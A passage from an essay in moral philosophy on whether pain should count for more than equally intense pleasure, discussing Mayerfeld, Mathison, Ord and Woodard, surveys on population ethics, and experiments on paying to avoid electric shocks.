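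The objection depends on where we put the extra weight on suffering. Knutsson notes that suffering can affect the value of the world in two steps: it makes someone's life worse, and that makes the world worse. Ord's example puts the extra weight in the second step. We could instead put it in the first and say that a pain reduces a person's wellbeing by three times as much as an equally intense pleasure raises it. Whatever benefits everyone would then improve the world, and the hungry filmgoer could stay in her seat, because she had already given her hunger its full weight when she decided that the ending was worth it.

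This reply requires a measure of intensity that doesn't depend on wellbeing, and Ord says we lack one. The noticeable step and the matching of sensations are both candidates. Neither is very reliable, but even an unreliable measure is enough to make the view coherent.

### The case for giving pain more weight

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good. He thinks that intensities are facts we can compare, at least roughly. Mathison reports that Mayerfeld asks us to imagine an episode of extreme suffering and one of equally intense happiness. Mayerfeld thinks the happiness would have to last much longer, or be much more intense, to make up for the suffering.

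He also imagines a drug that produces joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents, with no side effects. If pleasure and pain were symmetrical, the invention of this drug would matter as much as that of anaesthesia. Most people don't think it would, even when the choice is between anaesthesia on one day and the joy drug on another for the same patient. Nobody is distressed at going through an ordinary day without the drug, but the thought of surgery while fully awake is horrifying.

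Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld's conclusion but doesn't think these cases establish it, because they run together two claims:

- The worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures.
- Pain counts for more than pleasure of the same intensity.

He finds it very plausible that human pleasures reach a limit well before human pains do. A massage stops being pleasant if it goes on long enough, and a person can have too much wine, sex or Bach, but burning someone with more matches just causes more pain. If so, then when we try to imagine a joy as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic, we probably imagine something weaker. Our preference for anaesthesia would then be right even if equal intensities had equal weight.

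Extreme cases can't show whether pain can be more intense than pleasure or counts for more at the same intensity. Suppose pleasures go up to 100 and pains down to −1,000, with equal weights. An hour of the worst pain then takes ten hours of the best pleasure to offset. It also takes ten hours if pleasures and pains both stop at 100 but pain has ten times the weight. The two views differ only about milder feelings. An hour of pain at 5 takes one hour of pleasure at 5 to offset on the first view, and ten hours on the second. It is much less obvious that an hour of mild headache offsets ten hours of an equally mild pleasure.

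One of Mathison's own cases partly avoids this problem. It adapts an example of Parfit's in which a patient wakes up in hospital unsure whether he has already had a very painful operation or will have it later today. Either way, he will remember nothing afterwards. He would much rather learn that the operation is over, and would be filled with dread if it was still to come. If the procedure caused great happiness instead, he would hope that it was still to come, but would be only mildly disappointed to learn that he had already had it. We can choose a moderate happiness and then a pain equal to it, so the pain needn't be too intense for any pleasure to match.

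Dread is much stronger than mild disappointment, but its strength isn't clear evidence of how bad the pain will be. Dread is itself unpleasant, and people may feel it because dreading injuries kept their ancestors alive.

Mathison prefers to look at pain and pleasure separately. Mayerfeld thinks that twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse suffering than a lifetime of bleakness with few comforts and no close companions. Mathison finds nothing similar for pleasure, since he wouldn't prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild enjoyment. He concludes that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, but that the value of pleasure doesn't rise faster than its intensity.

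This test doesn't require us to imagine a pleasure as intense as torture, but it still depends on how intense each feeling is. Suppose torture is 100,000 times as intense as bleakness, while euphoria is only 100 times as intense as a back rub. If value is proportional to intensity, twelve hours of torture are as bad as 1.2 million hours of bleakness (about 137 years), and twelve hours of euphoria are as good as 1,200 hours of back rubs (50 days). These figures fit both of Mathison's judgements without any extra weighting.

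The duration method would make Mathison's conclusion impossible, because it counts a pain as ten times as intense whenever it is ten times as bad per hour. He therefore needs a different measure of intensity, and he relies on a rough sense of it, like the one patients use when a nurse asks them to rate their pain out of ten.

Even if the two curves have different shapes, pain need not always count for more. If the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity and the value of a pleasure is just its intensity, then at an intensity of 10 the pain matters ten times as much as the pleasure, but at 0.5 it matters half as much. Someone who wants pain to count for more at every intensity has to add that assumption.

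Giving pain a constant extra weight has a different problem. Woodard notes that if relieving a unit of suffering always matters three times as much as adding a unit of happiness, the importance of a one-unit improvement suddenly drops by two thirds at the hedonic zero, where suffering ends and happiness begins. It is odd for this point to make such a difference when no other point does. Mayerfeld's view avoids the sudden drop because the importance of relief grows as suffering gets worse.

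People may also favour relieving pain because the sufferer is usually worse off. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, contrasted a suffering person's call for help with the lack of any similar call from "a man who is doing well anyway". Ord suggests a case that separates concern for the worst off from the view that pain has special importance. You can either spare a very fortunate and happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. People who would choose the second, or hesitate, are at least partly moved by concern for the worst off.

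None of this refutes the asymmetric view. G. E. Moore, who thought that pain is much worse than pleasure is good, pointed out that we have no right to assume ethical truths are symmetrical just because that would be simpler. But the examples that make the asymmetry seem obvious all involve extreme pain, and a difference in intensity between the pain and the pleasure explains these examples at least as well.

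### Surveys about happy and unhappy people

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied how people weigh happiness against suffering across a whole population. Participants thought that creating an unhappy life was about as bad as creating a happy life was good, which the philosopher William MacAskill cites as evidence of symmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that he omits the study's asymmetrical results. When asked what mix of people would make a population good overall, participants wanted more happy people than unhappy ones.

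One survey, for example, asked online workers to fill in the percentages of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people at which it would be better for a world to exist than not. It also asked them the same question about mild happiness and unhappiness. The researchers got similar results in a pilot study that described the feelings more concretely, with examples such as torture, falling in love, mild headaches and a good meal.

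We can convert each answer into a weight. If a fraction *p* of the people must be happy for the world to break even, then one unhappy person offsets *p*/(1 − *p*) happy ones:

| Share who must be happy | Happy people needed per unhappy person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

But someone could answer 75% without thinking that pain counts triple. "Extremely happy" and "extremely unhappy" name the far ends of two ranges, and if torture is three times as intense as falling in love, someone who weights pleasure and pain equally would give the same answer. The question about mild feelings is more informative because most mild pains probably have a pleasure of equal intensity, but the words "mildly happy" and "mildly unhappy" don't guarantee that the two feelings being compared are equally intense.

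The symmetrical result is no easier to interpret. If people rate how good or bad it is to create a life on a scale with as many steps below zero as above it, they put the best lives at one end and the worst at the other. The two ratings are then equal in size whether or not people think the best life would make up for the worst.

Another difficulty is that these questions assign the happiness and the suffering to different people. Mathison describes surveys, published by Erik Nord and colleagues in 1999, in which people chose between treating a slight impairment and a very severe one. People who imagined facing an equal risk of both were roughly indifferent between curing the slight one and partly relieving the severe one. When the impairments belonged to different people, participants preferred treating one severe case to treating a few hundred slight ones. So people can value two benefits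 equally within one life and still give far more weight to the one that helps someone worse off when the benefits go to different people. Griffin likewise thought it takes much more benefit to justify suffering when someone other than the beneficiary has to bear it.

A person who wants three happy strangers for every unhappy one might still accept equal amounts of pleasure and pain in her own life. Her three-to-one ratio would reflect a view about fairness, so it would be weak evidence about whether her own pleasures and pains cancel out.

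### What people pay to avoid pain

Experiments with real pain avoid some of these problems because participants don't have to imagine what the pain is like. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Ivo Vlaev and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers electric shocks and asked how much of their cash in hand they would pay to avoid more. Volunteers offered more to avoid the same medium shock when their other recent shocks had been weak rather than strong, and when they had more cash to spend in that round.

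In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014), people chose between smaller sums of money with fewer electric shocks and larger sums with more. The shocks would go either to them or to an anonymous stranger. On average, they gave up about twice as much money per shock to spare the stranger as to spare themselves. The shocks were of the same kind, so how much a shock hurts can't explain the difference in price.

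Money prices reveal decision utility. To learn how a pleasure compares with a pain, we would also need the price of a pleasure. Suppose Ann would pay £4 to avoid a shock and £4 for a short massage. If those prices don't change when we combine the two, she is indifferent between having both and having neither. This is an indirect version of the acceptance test, using money. We learn from it which massage offsets which shock for her, but not whether the two are equally intense, so we can't use it to show whether pain has extra weight.

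Such trades may also exaggerate the importance of pain, because people dislike losses. Most of Cooper and colleagues' participants weighed a fall in life satisfaction more heavily than an equal rise, even though lower satisfaction needn't have involved much suffering. If people treat a shock as a loss and a massage as a gain, they could demand extra pleasure in exchange for the shock simply because they dislike losses.

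### Judging from inside and outside the pain

All these answers depend on when we ask. Suppose someone sitting comfortably at home accepts ten minutes of severe pain for a wonderful evening. Halfway through the pain, she might give up the evening, and a good deal more, to make it stop. At the end of the evening, she might say the pain was well worth it. The acceptance test gives different results at different times for the same pain and pleasure.

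Comfortable people are poor judges of pain they aren't feeling. Woodard cites research on "affective forecasting" that found people are fairly good at predicting whether they will like or dislike something, but much worse at predicting how strongly and for how long. The errors affect good and bad experiences alike. He also mentions some evidence that people are less aware of their bad feelings than of their good ones. If so, comfortable people might accept too much pain.

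*Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay by Tomasik, notes that most of us wouldn't accept minutes of torture in return for an equal number of minutes of any emotional event. This is probably true even of people who are comfortable when they choose, so the distorting effects of being in pain can't fully explain it. But the exchange compares the worst pain with the best pleasure, and it doesn't show whether the torture is worse because it is more intense or because pain counts for more than equally intense pleasure.

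Someone in agony has the opposite limitation. She knows exactly how bad the pain is, but she can hardly think about the pleasure she is giving up. If we let her set the exchange rate, we should also consider what someone at the height of bliss would say about a pain she can barely remember. Shulman suggests that a judge who had felt both extreme pain and extreme pleasure would be less inclined to give pain priority, because people have had so little experience of pleasure that intense. That may be so, but even this judge would have to compare them from memory, in a mood closer to one than to the other.
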